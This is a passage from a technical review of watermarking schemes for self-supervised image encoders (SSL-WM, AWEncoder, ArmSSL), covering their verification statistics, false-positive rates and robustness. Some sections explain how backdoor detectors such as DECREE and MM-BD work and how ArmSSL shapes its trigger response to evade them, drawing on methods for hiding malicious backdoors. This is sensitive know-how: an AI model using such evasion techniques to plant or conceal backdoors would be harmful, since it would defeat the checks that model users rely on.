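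A classifier trained on ordinary embeddings should mislabel most images whose embeddings have moved this far. The owner can't predict the wrong labels, so they measure the share of images whose label changes when they add the trigger. If that share exceeds a threshold, they call the suspect a copy. Wu and colleagues don't give a value for the threshold.

They watermarked a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a published MoCo v2 encoder trained on ImageNet, then built classifiers for three tasks on each. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed. Clean encoders have no watermark. The last column shows the effect of a wrong trigger on the watermarked encoders.

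| Encoder | Task | Clean | Watermarked | Watermarked, wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 22.1 | 91.8 | 8.3 |
| SimCLR | Traffic signs | 37.4 | 93.4 | 22.3 |
| SimCLR | House numbers | 54.9 | 80.1 | 41.9 |
| MoCo v2 | STL-10 | 7.0 | 90.5 | 8.2 |
| MoCo v2 | Traffic signs | 12.5 | 93.9 | 9.3 |
| MoCo v2 | House numbers | 4.5 | 84.4 | 2.2 |

The MoCo v2 results are clear on all three tasks. With SimCLR, the gap between the watermarked and clean encoders shrinks as the task's images become less like the owner's. The gap is 70 points on STL-10 (whose ten classes nearly match those of CIFAR-10), 56 on traffic signs, and 25 on house numbers.

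The watermark is somewhat weaker on house numbers. The owner trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the loss doesn't require house numbers to move as far as those photographs. But most of the shrinkage comes from the clean encoder, where the trigger changed more than half of the labels. The SimCLR classifier was only about 67% accurate on this task, so many of its labels were probably uncertain enough for any disturbance to change them. The trigger is also large relative to the images, covering 10 by 10 pixels, or almost a tenth of a 32-by-32 image. Jiang and colleagues warn that the mismatch in labels may disappear when the new task's images are different enough from the owner's.

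The number of classes also affects a watermark's score. If a trigger makes a classifier give every image the same label, it changes 90% of the labels in a balanced ten-class task, because a tenth of the images already had that label. In a balanced two-class task, it changes only 50%. That is lower than the clean SimCLR encoder's score on house numbers, so no single threshold suits every task.

After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of the SimCLR encoder, the trigger still changed 82% to 87% of labels, but they didn't report how clean encoders behave after the same treatment. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did report this in *AWEncoder*, where they compared this watermark with their own. After they retrained the whole encoder on the new task, the trigger changed 42% to 62% of labels on watermarked encoders and 16% to 30% on clean ones. These ranges don't overlap, but three of the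 six watermarked results are below the 54.9% that a clean encoder scored in the original experiments. Wu and colleagues list reducing false positives as future work, and another team later forged their watermark.

### Training an encoder to resist a perturbation

Zhang and colleagues reverse the idea. They compute a faint noise pattern that makes the original encoder embed any image close to one secret picture (a plane, in their case), then train the encoder to ignore this noise. The noise changed 67.6% to 86.3% of labels on clean encoders but only 3.9% to 11.1% on watermarked ones. After retraining on the new task, the ranges were 60% to 66% for clean encoders and 18% to 24% for watermarked ones. The journal version, *AWEncoder* (2023), adds that the choice of secret picture made little difference.

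An independently trained encoder would look like a copy if the noise didn't fool it, which might happen if its maker had trained it adversarially. The team computed the noise to fool one particular encoder, and the clean encoders in the test appear to be the same ones before watermarking. Noise computed on a ResNet-50 changed 60% to 67% of labels on the watermarked ResNet-18 encoders, which is some evidence that the noise carries over between encoders. But the team reports no test of the owner's noise on an independently trained encoder.

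### Drawing triggered images together

When a trigger merely confuses an innocent classifier, the labels change, but usually to a variety of other labels. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, look for a more specific effect, in which nearly all triggered images get the same label. They add the following loss to the encoder's ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{wm} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(e(x_i \oplus w),\; e(x_j \oplus w)\big)$$

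Here $e$ is the encoder and $x_i \oplus w$ is image $i$ with the trigger $w$ added. The loss is lowest when the embeddings of all triggered images point in the same direction, whatever the images show. A classifier that receives almost the same vector every time gives almost the same scores, and therefore usually the same label. The label depends on where the shared embedding falls among the thief's classes, and the owner doesn't need to know it.

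The effect must also extend to kinds of pictures the owner never used. Lv and colleagues therefore take 8,000 images from several sources, choosing among CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10 and a set of traffic signs. The loss compares pairs across these sources, so the encoder has to map a triggered truck and a triggered stop sign to the same place. They hope that an encoder that ignores the differences between a few kinds of pictures will also ignore the differences between other kinds.

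To test this fairly, the team left out whichever dataset the suspect classifier was going to use. This makes little difference for CINIC-10, one of their four image tasks, because its images come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The traffic-sign task is the best test on a truly new kind of image.

### The entropy test

The obvious test is to count how many triggered images get the most common label. Lv and colleagues decided against it because a high share means different things with ten classes and with a thousand. They use the Shannon entropy of the labels instead:

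$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where $M$ is the number of classes and $y_i$ is the share of images with label $i$. The entropy is 0 if every image gets the same label. It is highest, at $\log_2 M$, if all labels are equally common, which gives 3.32 for ten classes and 5.43 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would turn the test upside down.)

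The owner collects several sets of ordinary images suited to the suspect's task, with equal numbers from each class. The team used 30 per class. The owner then adds the trigger to the images in such a set, sends everything to the suspect, and computes the entropy of the labels for each set. With $n$ clean sets and one triggered set, this gives $n+1$ values. If $H_w$ is the entropy for the triggered set and the medians cover all $n+1$ values, then

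$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\big(\,|H_j - \text{median}(H)|\,\big), \qquad \text{outlier index} = \frac{\text{median}(H) - H_w}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. A single extreme value hardly affects it, which is useful because the triggered set's entropy is one of the values. The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve, so the index estimates how many standard deviations the triggered set's entropy lies below the median. The owner claims the encoder if the index is above 3.

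The test needs only labels, so a thief can't defeat it by withholding class probabilities. The owner has to know roughly what the classes are to collect suitable images for each. Lv and colleagues advise mixing a small portion of triggered images with many ordinary ones, so that the suspect doesn't notice a run of nearly identical embeddings.

### A ten-class example

Suppose a suspect sorts pictures into ten classes, and the owner sends eight clean sets of 300 images. The classifier makes some mistakes, so the labels aren't perfectly even. The eight entropies are 3.29, 3.30, 3.30, 3.31, 3.31, 3.31, 3.32 and 3.32. Of 300 triggered images, 255 get the label "truck", and each of the other nine labels appears five times. The entropy of the triggered set is

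$$H_w = -0.85\log_2 0.85 \;-\; 9 \times \tfrac{1}{60}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{60} = 0.20 + 0.89 = 1.09$$

The median of all nine values is 3.31. Three of them equal it, four are 0.01 away, one is 0.02 away, and the triggered set is 2.22 away, so the MAD is 0.01. The outlier index is 2.22 / 0.0148, or about 150, far above the threshold. The test took 2,700 queries, and would take 11,610 with as many sets for the 43 traffic signs.

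Now suppose the encoder is innocent, but the trigger happens to make a few more pictures look like trucks. Of the 300 images, 66 get that label, and each of the other labels appears 26 times. The entropy falls only slightly, to 3.233, but the index is 5.2, so the owner makes a false accusation. The index measures the drop in entropy relative to the variation between clean sets, so when those sets are very consistent, even a slight effect of the trigger can push the index over the threshold.

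### Results on direct copies

Lv and colleagues watermarked six encoders: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL, CLIP, BiGAN (which learns by generating images) and the text encoder BERT. They built three or four classifiers on each encoder, with and without the watermark. The last column gives the change in the classifiers' accuracy after watermarking.

| Encoder | Classifiers | Index, clean | Index, watermarked | Change in accuracy (points) |
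|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 4 | −1.74 to 0.02 | 22.24 to 99.45 | −1.0 to +0.2 |
| MoCo v2 | 4 | −3.92 to −0.31 | 27.26 to 99.45 | −2.5 to −0.4 |
| BYOL | 4 | −1.09 to −0.57 | 3.67 to 32.54 | +3.1 to +5.6 |
| CLIP | 3 | −3.59 to 0.14 | 4.22 to 57.07 | −3.3 to +2.5 |
| BiGAN | 4 | −1.62 to 0.67 | 3.74 to 27.09 | −5.7 to −2.2 |
| BERT | 3 | −0.09 to 1.22 | 16.18 to 63.42 | −1.5 to +0.1 |

The test was correct for all 44 classifiers. The watermarked ones had a mean index of 33.50, and the highest index for a clean one was 1.22. Three of the watermarked classifiers passed only narrowly, with indices below 4.3. The watermark also worked on the traffic signs, with indices from 5.94 to 53.97 across the five image encoders.

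The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 0.41%, which is low mainly because all four BYOL classifiers improved. Lv and colleagues suggest that random noise may have helped the encoder escape a poor solution. The average loss over the other five encoders is 1.4 percentage points. BiGAN lost the most, including 5.7 points on traffic signs.

The time needed for watermarking also varied. BYOL's training time doubled, from 919 to 1,833 minutes on a server with two consumer graphics cards, while BiGAN's rose by only 32 minutes. For CLIP, the team started from OpenAI's published encoder and added the watermark in 318 minutes. The paper reports an average of 1,991 extra minutes, but that figure is the total for all six encoders.

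### How many clean models stand behind the threshold

Lv and colleagues justify the threshold of 3 by noting that 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. They conclude from this that a model with an index above 3 has at least a 99.7% probability of being watermarked, which is a common misreading of a p-value.

Even the weaker claim that few innocent models would exceed 3 needs evidence. The bell curve describes clean sets of images, but the owner compares them with a triggered set, and a trigger can affect an innocent classifier too. The paper also doesn't state how many clean sets the team used. With a handful, the MAD is a rough estimate, and values above 3 become more common than the rule suggests.

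The indices of the clean classifiers in the experiments don't fit the bell curve well. Two of the 22 are −3.59 or lower. If the index followed a standard bell curve and the classifiers were independent, the chance of that would be about six in a million. The test wouldn't flag these two classifiers, because it flags only positive indices, and a negative index means that the triggered images got more varied labels than usual. But they show that an index can reach a magnitude of 3 or 4 without any watermark, at least in the negative direction.

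The direct evidence on false accusations comes from those 22 clean classifiers, none of which was falsely accused. If they count as independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. But they share six encoders, one of which handles text, and counting encoders instead of classifiers raises the limit to 39%.

When Jiang and colleagues later repeated the test, clean classifiers had indices from 1.72 to 4.53, so the threshold of 3 would have led to at least one false accusation. The watermarked classifiers scored between 17.56 and 31.43. A threshold of 10 would have separated the two groups in this experiment, but it would have missed six of the 22 watermarked classifiers in the original experiments. Even a threshold just above 4.53 would have missed three of them. Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own watermark, and they may have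 chosen a trigger or image sets that made the clean classifiers less stable.

The same repetition suggests that the weakness is more in the index than in the watermark. On every task tested, more than 85% of triggered images got the same label if the encoder was watermarked, while the most common label on clean encoders accounted for only 10% to 15%. Lv and colleagues rejected this simple count because it depends on the number of classes. An owner could account for that by building a few classifiers for the suspect's task on encoders known to be innocent and checking how high the count gets.

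### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise

In their main experiments, Lv and colleagues froze the image encoders and trained only the classifiers on top of them. A thief who wants the best accuracy would also train the encoder further. The team did this with SimCLR on four tasks and CLIP on three, and the index stayed above 21 every time. In five of the seven cases, it was higher than with a frozen encoder.

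The largest increase was for SimCLR on traffic signs, where fine-tuning raised the accuracy from 64% to 98% and the index from 53 to 481. A more accurate classifier labels balanced sets of images more evenly, so the entropies of the clean sets lie closer together and the MAD shrinks. The index then grows even if the triggered images get the same labels as before, so the ninefold increase doesn't mean that the watermark became nine times stronger.

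The same effect could hurt an innocent suspect with a very accurate classifier. If the classifier made no mistakes on the clean sets, their entropies would be identical and the MAD would be zero. A single mislabelled image in the triggered set would then make the index infinite. A clean BiGAN classifier with 96% accuracy on traffic signs had an index of only 0.67, so high accuracy doesn't always lead to a false accusation. But the team reports no results for clean image classifiers after full fine-tuning, where the danger seems greatest.

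In a separate experiment, the thief used 30% of the test images for further training. The index stayed well above 3 at two learning rates. The larger rate made accuracy unstable on three of the image tasks.

Pruning eventually removes the watermark, but by then it has ruined the model. With fewer than 30% of the weights removed from the SimCLR classifiers, accuracy held up and the index was far above the threshold. With 90% removed, the index fell below 3, but average accuracy on the four image tasks fell to 17.5%. Guessing would score 10% on three of those tasks, which have ten classes each. Lv and colleagues suspect that triggered and ordinary images activate similar neurons, so a thief can't prune the watermark without damaging the rest of the model.

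They also added as much noise to incoming images as a thief could without losing more than three points of accuracy, and the index was still at least 22.97. All these attacks are fairly ordinary. Another team later detected the watermark using the tight cluster of triggered embeddings that makes the test work.

### SSLGuard without its embeddings

Lv and colleagues also tried to detect SSLGuard's watermark through a classifier. They watermarked ResNet-18 encoders with SSLGuard and SSL-WM, built classifiers on them, and applied the entropy test to the classifiers.

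| Task | SSLGuard | SSL-WM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.675 | 88.95 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.674 | 47.06 |
| Traffic signs | 0.305 | 68.01 |
| STL-10 | 3.512 | 50.17 |

The test verified SSLGuard on only one of the four tasks, STL-10, where the result narrowly exceeded the threshold. The other three failures are unsurprising because SSLGuard's training does not require a classifier to give triggered images the same label.

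The comparison may still understate how visible SSLGuard is in a downstream classifier's labels. In their pilot study, Jiang and colleagues found that SSLGuard's triggered embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other, the same as for SSL-WM. Embeddings that similar should usually get the same label. Trigger size could explain the difference, since the trigger covered only 1.56% of each image in the comparison by Lv and colleagues, against 35% in SSLGuard's main experiments. Repeating the comparison with the larger trigger would test this. To be a practical option here, SSLGuard would need a new test as well as a new trigger, because its owner has no established way to read it from labels.

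### No tests on extracted copies

These experiments test only direct copies of the watermarked encoder. Wu and colleagues fine-tune or prune some of the copies, but state that how the thief gets the encoder is outside their scope. Lv and colleagues leave extraction to future work and add that nobody knows whether a thief could extract an encoder when its owner offers only a classifier built on it. But an owner who sells embeddings faces a simpler threat, since a customer could use them to extract a copy of the encoder and then build a classifier on that copy.

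There is good reason to doubt that either watermark would pass into such a copy, since neither team simulated extraction during watermarking, whereas Cong and colleagues did so for SSLGuard. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as SSL-WM, instead builds the trigger from ordinary content. The owner secretly chooses a way to combine two images from different classes, such as cropping and pasting, and trains the model to give the result a third label. A copier's own images then contain the same features as the trigger, and the model's outputs for triggered images resemble its ordinary outputs. On extracted copies, an average of 83.25% of triggered images got the secret response, against a threshold of 30%. The average was 64.04% when the copy had a different architecture from the victim.

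Those averages mix ordinary classifiers with self-supervised models, so they don't show how well the method would protect an encoder whose later tasks are unknown. An encoder's owner can't choose a third label from classes a thief hasn't picked yet.

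## ArmSSL: a watermark built to escape detection and removal

SSL-WM trains an encoder to give almost the same embedding to every triggered image, and a thief can look for that similarity. Jiang and colleagues found that in encoders watermarked with SSLGuard or SSL-WM, the embeddings of triggered images had a cosine similarity of 0.99, even for images of different classes, such as a truck and a stop sign, compared with 0.85 for clean images of the same class.

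Existing backdoor detectors can find this kind of pattern, because a trigger watermark has the same structure as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model to make it misbehave when a trigger is present. A thief with a direct copy of an encoder has its weights and can run any backdoor detector on them. In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues ran two such detectors on the earlier watermarks and found the watermarks every time. Their own watermark, ArmSSL, is meant to avoid the cluster while keeping a trigger that works through downstream classifiers.

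### How the detectors find the cluster

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which examines the encoder itself. It searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Every encoder has such a pattern if it can cover enough of the picture, because the covered images become nearly identical. A clean encoder needs a large pattern, while one with a backdoor needs only a small patch because it has already been trained to give images with the trigger similar embeddings. DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern is less than a tenth of the largest possible size.

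In tests on 444 encoders, DECREE missed 3 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. The method also worked with images from outside the encoder's training set, so a thief doesn't need the owner's data.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, examine a classifier instead. For each class, their method searches for the input that gives the class its largest lead, meaning the gap between its score and the next highest. A backdoor tends to give one class a far larger lead than the others. The method fits a curve to the leads of all the classes except the one with the largest, then computes

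$$p = 1 - H(r)^{K-1}$$

where $r$ is the largest lead, $K$ is the number of classes, and $H(r)$ is the share of the fitted curve that lies below $r$. With ten classes, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the largest lead exceeds 99.4% of the curve. The search starts from random pixels, so it needs no photographs at all.

Wang and colleagues developed MM-BD for classifiers trained on triggered images. With SSL-WM, only the encoder trains on them, but MM-BD still works. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, an STL-10 classifier built on a clean encoder had a p-value of 0.113, while one built on an encoder with SSL-WM had a p-value of 0.028. They also tested 64 watermarked and 64 clean classifiers on each of four tasks, and MM-BD identified all of them correctly.

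DECREE correctly classified 99.22% of the encoders in the tests of both SSL-WM and SSLGuard. In each case it found all 64 watermarked encoders and wrongly flagged one of 64 clean ones. The triggers it reconstructed also closely resembled the real ones.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that SSLGuard, SSL-WM and the watermark by Wu and colleagues can't survive detection or removal. But they report no detection results for the third watermark, and no MM-BD results for SSLGuard. They also don't show whether a thief who has found the trigger in SSLGuard or SSL-WM can then remove its effect, though knowing the trigger probably makes removal much easier.

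### Why SSL-WM passed its own tests

Lv and colleagues tested whether a thief could detect SSL-WM and concluded that it was stealthy. They used six detectors but not MM-BD or DECREE, although both were public before their paper appeared at a conference in February 2024. Their own plots showed the triggered images in a cluster separate from all the ordinary ones.

Two of the six detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, look for a trigger that sends images to one class of a classifier. Feng and colleagues had already shown why these tools can miss backdoors in encoders. They planted a backdoor that tied the trigger to a picture of a house number. Neural Cleanse detected it through a house-number classifier, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor through classifiers for STL-10 and traffic signs, which have no class matching the picture, with scores of 1.23 and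 1.49. ABS failed on the same two tasks.

The results for SSL-WM were also less reassuring than Lv and colleagues suggest. Neural Cleanse found suspicious classes in three of the four encoders tested, and ABS in two. Lv and colleagues counted these as failed detections because the reconstructed triggers barely overlapped with the real one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0 for Neural Cleanse and at most 0.09 for ABS. But a thief who only wanted to know whether an encoder had a watermark might have found three positive results out of four good enough. Those results would mean little if the tools flagged clean encoders just as often, but the team doesn't report how often that happened.

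The mismatch did protect the watermark from removal. After attempts to erase it with the reconstructed triggers, the outlier index stayed between 4.52 and 38.16, above the threshold of 3.

The Local Outlier Factor, another of the detectors, caught only 1.4% of triggered images on average. It compares how crowded the area around an embedding is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. Lv and colleagues suspect that it fails because a triggered image's neighbours are other triggered images, whose surroundings are equally crowded. If they are right, the tight cluster that exposes the watermark to DECREE also hides it from this detector.

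### How ArmSSL spreads the triggered images out

ArmSSL controls where each triggered image's embedding lies relative to that of its own clean version, instead of bringing triggered images close to each other. The owner clusters some of the training images by their embeddings, which requires no labels, and picks one cluster at random as the source. They take 200 images from it (500 for an ImageNet encoder) and add the trigger to a copy of each. The resulting pairs of clean and triggered images, called probe pairs, are used for both training and verification.

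Let $f$ be the original encoder, $f'$ the watermarked one, $x_i$ a clean source image and $x_i^t$ its triggered version. With $S$ pairs, the first loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{wm} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left|\cos\big(f'(x_i),\, f'(x_i^t)\big)\right|$$

It reaches its minimum of 0 when the two embeddings in every pair are at right angles. With a clean encoder, a small patch barely changes an image's embedding, so the cosine stays close to 1.

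This loss alone could still produce a cluster, because all the triggered images could move to the same new place. The owner therefore assigns them in groups to the centres of the other clusters and pulls each one towards its assigned centre $a_{(i)}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{entgl} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Big(1 - \cos\big(f'(x_i^t),\, a_{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

Suppose there are nine other clusters, their centres have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each other, and equal numbers of triggered images sit exactly on each centre. About one pair of triggered images in nine then shares a centre and has a similarity of 1, while the rest have a similarity of 0.2. The average is 0.29, far below the 0.99 that DECREE looks for. Feng and colleagues coincidentally measured the same average for triggered images on a clean encoder. The owner's trigger no longer meets DECREE's condition for a suspicious pattern, so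 nothing steers DECREE's search towards it.

A further loss makes the whole set of triggered embeddings resemble a set of ordinary ones. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which turns a comparison in hundreds of dimensions into many comparisons along a line. The owner picks a random direction, projects both sets of embeddings onto it, sorts the two lists of numbers, and compares them rank by rank. For two sets of $n$ embeddings and $J$ directions, a standard form is

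$$\mathcal{L}_{dis} = \left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(u^{\,j}_{(k)} - v^{\,j}_{(k)}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $u^{\,j}_{(k)}$ and $v^{\,j}_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th smallest projections of the ordinary and triggered embeddings onto direction $j$. If the ordinary images project to 0, 1 and 2 and the triggered ones to 1, 1 and 1, the averages match but the distance is 0.82. The loss therefore penalises a tight cluster even when it sits in the middle of the ordinary images. If the triggered images project to 2, 0 and 1, the distance is zero, because only the sorted values count.

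Jiang and colleagues adapted this part from research on hiding malicious backdoors in encoders. Watermark owners and backdoor attackers have the same reason to avoid creating a cluster.

The last loss keeps the encoder useful. For $N$ ordinary training images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{ref} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f'(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

so the watermarked encoder's embeddings stay close to the original's. SSL-WM instead repeats the encoder's ordinary self-supervised training alongside the watermark loss. Jiang and colleagues object that this is slow and that the blurring and other alterations in that training can damage the trigger.

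The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ref} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{wm} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{entgl} + \mathcal{L}_{dis})$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. For the first few passes through the data, the owner leaves out the $\beta$ term, so the encoder learns to respond to the trigger before it learns to hide the response. Adding the watermark to a SimCLR encoder accounted for between 4% and 8% of the total training time.

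### Hiding from DECREE and MM-BD

DECREE flagged 8 of 64 encoders with ArmSSL and 2 of 64 clean ones. Chance could explain much of this small difference. MM-BD flagged none of the 64 watermarked classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10, one on STL-10, and four on the remaining task.

Jiang and colleagues report these results as detection accuracies of 50% to 55% and compare them with random guessing. A detector that called every model clean would also score 50%, and the detectors here called nearly every model clean. The share of watermarks found is more informative, and it fell from 100% for the earlier schemes to between 0% and 12.5% for ArmSSL.

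The team designed ArmSSL with these two detectors in mind, so the results don't show that it would escape others. They report no tests with the six detectors that Lv and colleagues used, some of which examine incoming images rather than the model. Unusually, a small patch moves an image from one cluster to another in ArmSSL, and nobody seems to have built a detector that looks for this. Feng and colleagues had acknowledged that DECREE may miss stealthy backdoors and patterns that cover the whole image. They also built a backdoor that evaded DECREE, but it worked on only 69.9% of triggered images instead of 99.9%. ArmSSL may lose less effectiveness by hiding because its owner doesn't need triggered images to reach a particular class.

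### Testing a suspect with probe pairs

An owner with embedding access sends both images of each probe pair to the suspect encoder and computes the cosine between their embeddings. The cosine should be near 0 if the encoder has the watermark and near 1 if it doesn't. The owner then uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the average of $1 - |\cos|$ exceeds a margin.

This test compares two embeddings from the same suspect, so it doesn't depend on the victim's coordinates as SSLGuard's does. Shuffling the coordinates or inserting zeros leaves every cosine unchanged, but adding the same large vector to every embedding would push the cosines towards 1. The owner could subtract the suspect's average embedding first, but would then have to measure the false-positive rate again. Jiang and colleagues report no tests of disguised embeddings.

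With classifier access, the owner compares class probabilities instead. If $d_i$ is the drop in probability when the trigger is added to image $i$, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average drop, $s$ is the standard deviation of the drops, $n$ is the number of pairs and $\tau$ is the margin. The margin was 0.15 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 0.2 for those trained on ImageNet itself. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as proof of copying. (The paper also describes the measure as the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, but its hypotheses are about a drop.)

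The owner sends the suspect classifier pictures from their own training set, even if they are unrelated to the classifier's task. A traffic-sign classifier might receive photographs of frogs. Its labels for them are meaningless, but its probabilities still shift when the trigger moves a frog's embedding to another cluster. The owner therefore doesn't have to collect images for each task, as they would with SSL-WM. But Lv and colleagues warn that a suspect might discard pictures unrelated to its task. The test also needs probabilities, so a thief could block it by returning only labels, which are enough for SSL-WM.

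ArmSSL needs fairly few queries. The table gives p-values for four classifiers built on a watermarked encoder that had trained on Imagenette.

| Probe pairs | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.018 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.011 |
| 50 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
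| 200 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 500 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Twenty pairs are enough to detect the copy on all four tasks at the 0.05 significance level, but on only two at the stricter 0.001 level. Jiang and colleagues recommend 200 pairs, which take 400 queries and about ten seconds. The SSL-WM example in the previous section took 2,700 queries for ten classes.

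### Why innocent encoders get p-values near 1

An ordinary t-test gives innocent models p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here almost all of their p-values are 0.98 or higher, because the test is for a drop larger than the margin, not just any drop.

Suppose an owner sends 200 pairs and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Average drop in probability | p-value without a margin | p-value with a margin of 0.15 |
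|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.00025 | nearly 1 |
| 0.15 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00025 |

The second row shows why the margin is useful. Any patch on a picture can lower an innocent classifier's confidence a little, and without a margin the test would count that drop as theft once the owner had sent enough images. Dataset inference and SSL-WM's outlier index both have this weakness. With a margin, sending more images gives stronger evidence that a small effect is below the margin.

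But the margin also makes the p-values of innocent models look more impressive than they are. A p-value of 1.00 means only that the average drop was clearly below 0.15 or 0.2. The false-positive rate depends on how many innocent classifiers respond to the trigger more strongly than that, which the p-value doesn't measure.

Some clean classifiers came close to the margin. Jiang and colleagues write that the p-values for clean classifiers range from 0.98 to 1.00, but their results include a 0.97 and a 0.89. A CIFAR-10 classifier on a clean Imagenette encoder had the p-value of 0.89, which means its average drop was only 1.2 standard errors below the margin. If the drops varied as in the example above, the average was about 0.13. A traffic-sign classifier on an ImageNet encoder had the p-value of 0.97, with a margin of 0.2 and 500 pairs. On the same assumption, its average drop was about 0.18,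 and a margin of 0.15 would have led to a false accusation.

The choice of margin therefore matters a great deal, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose 0.15 and 0.2. If they picked these values after seeing how clean encoders behaved, the low false-positive rate on those encoders is partly due to that choice. An owner should set the margin using one group of independent encoders and measure the false-positive rate on another.

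### The 64 independent encoders

Jiang and colleagues built 64 independent SimCLR encoders and tested classifiers based on them, and the test flagged none. Earlier encoder watermarks had much smaller checks. SSL-WM's 22 clean classifiers shared six encoders, and SSLGuard's check used only three clean encoders.

It is also a harder check. All 64 encoders had the same architecture as the victim. Some were trained on different data, some with different settings, and some with both. The rest used the same data and settings as the victim, so they differed from it only through chance events in training, such as the order of the images. ArmSSL did not flag even these encoders as stolen, with average p-values between 0.99 and 1.00. It can therefore distinguish copying an encoder from training on the same data, which dataset inference can't do.

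The paper gives the false-positive rate as 0.00%. If the true rate is $q$ and the encoders count as independent, the chance of no false accusations among 64 is $(1-q)^{64}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046$$

The result is thus compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 encoders with no false accusations. If the 64 were split evenly among the four kinds, the upper limit for any one kind, such as those with the victim's data and settings, would be 17%.

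All 64 encoders were trained with SimCLR, so the limit may not apply to other training methods. The team also tested 42 clean classifiers covering SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam and flagged none, but these classifiers were built on only nine encoders.

### The cost in accuracy

The watermark lowered the accuracy of encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.25 points with SimCLR and about 0.6 with MoCo v2 and SimSiam. For ImageNet encoders, the average drop was 1.13 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet encoders are easier to disturb because they have finer distinctions to learn.

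The paper's summary leaves out the Imagenette encoders, where the results are less consistent. The BYOL encoder lost 2.4 points of accuracy on average and 3.2 on house numbers. The SimCLR encoder lost up to 1.8 points on three tasks but gained 12.6 on house numbers, from 51.4% to 63.9%. A watermark is unlikely to improve an encoder that much, so the clean classifier probably trained badly.

ArmSSL still reduces accuracy much less than the rotation watermark, which lowered it by nearly 15 points in the ArmSSL team's comparison. The accuracy losses that SSL-WM's inventors measured were mostly somewhat larger than ArmSSL's, but the two teams used different encoders and settings.

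### Fine-tuning and pruning

With the full set of probe pairs, unaltered copies had average p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ on every task. To imitate a thief who adapts the encoder to a new task, Jiang and colleagues retrained all of its layers together with the classifier until accuracy stopped improving, which took 30 to 100 passes through the data. After this retraining, the highest average p-value on any of the ten tasks was 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-values stayed low even for encoders that had changed a great deal. For example, the ImageNet encoder's accuracy on house numbers rose from 66% to 96%, and its p-value was still 4.15 × 10⁻³³.

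This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the watermark. But the paper doesn't report separate results for innocent encoders fine-tuned in the same way. A network fully fine-tuned on traffic signs might respond to a frog image with a patch quite differently from one with a frozen encoder, so the false-positive rate for fine-tuned suspects remains uncertain.

Pruning weakened the evidence on several tasks, but mostly at levels that also reduced the classifier's accuracy. With 85% of the weights removed, the traffic-sign task had the highest p-value, 0.0098, and its accuracy had fallen from 76% to 66%. With 99% removed, the test failed on every task, and accuracy was between 10% and 25%.

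The embedding test held up less well to heavy pruning. It still worked with 60% of the weights removed, but at 85% the p-value was 1.00 for both encoders tested. By then, accuracy had fallen from 86% to 41% for the CIFAR-10 encoder and from 80% to 55% for the Imagenette one, a loss few thieves would accept. The team reports one result between those two levels, a p-value of 3.23 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the CIFAR-10 encoder with about 70% of the weights removed. The same value also appears among the results for classifier access, so it may not come from the embedding test.

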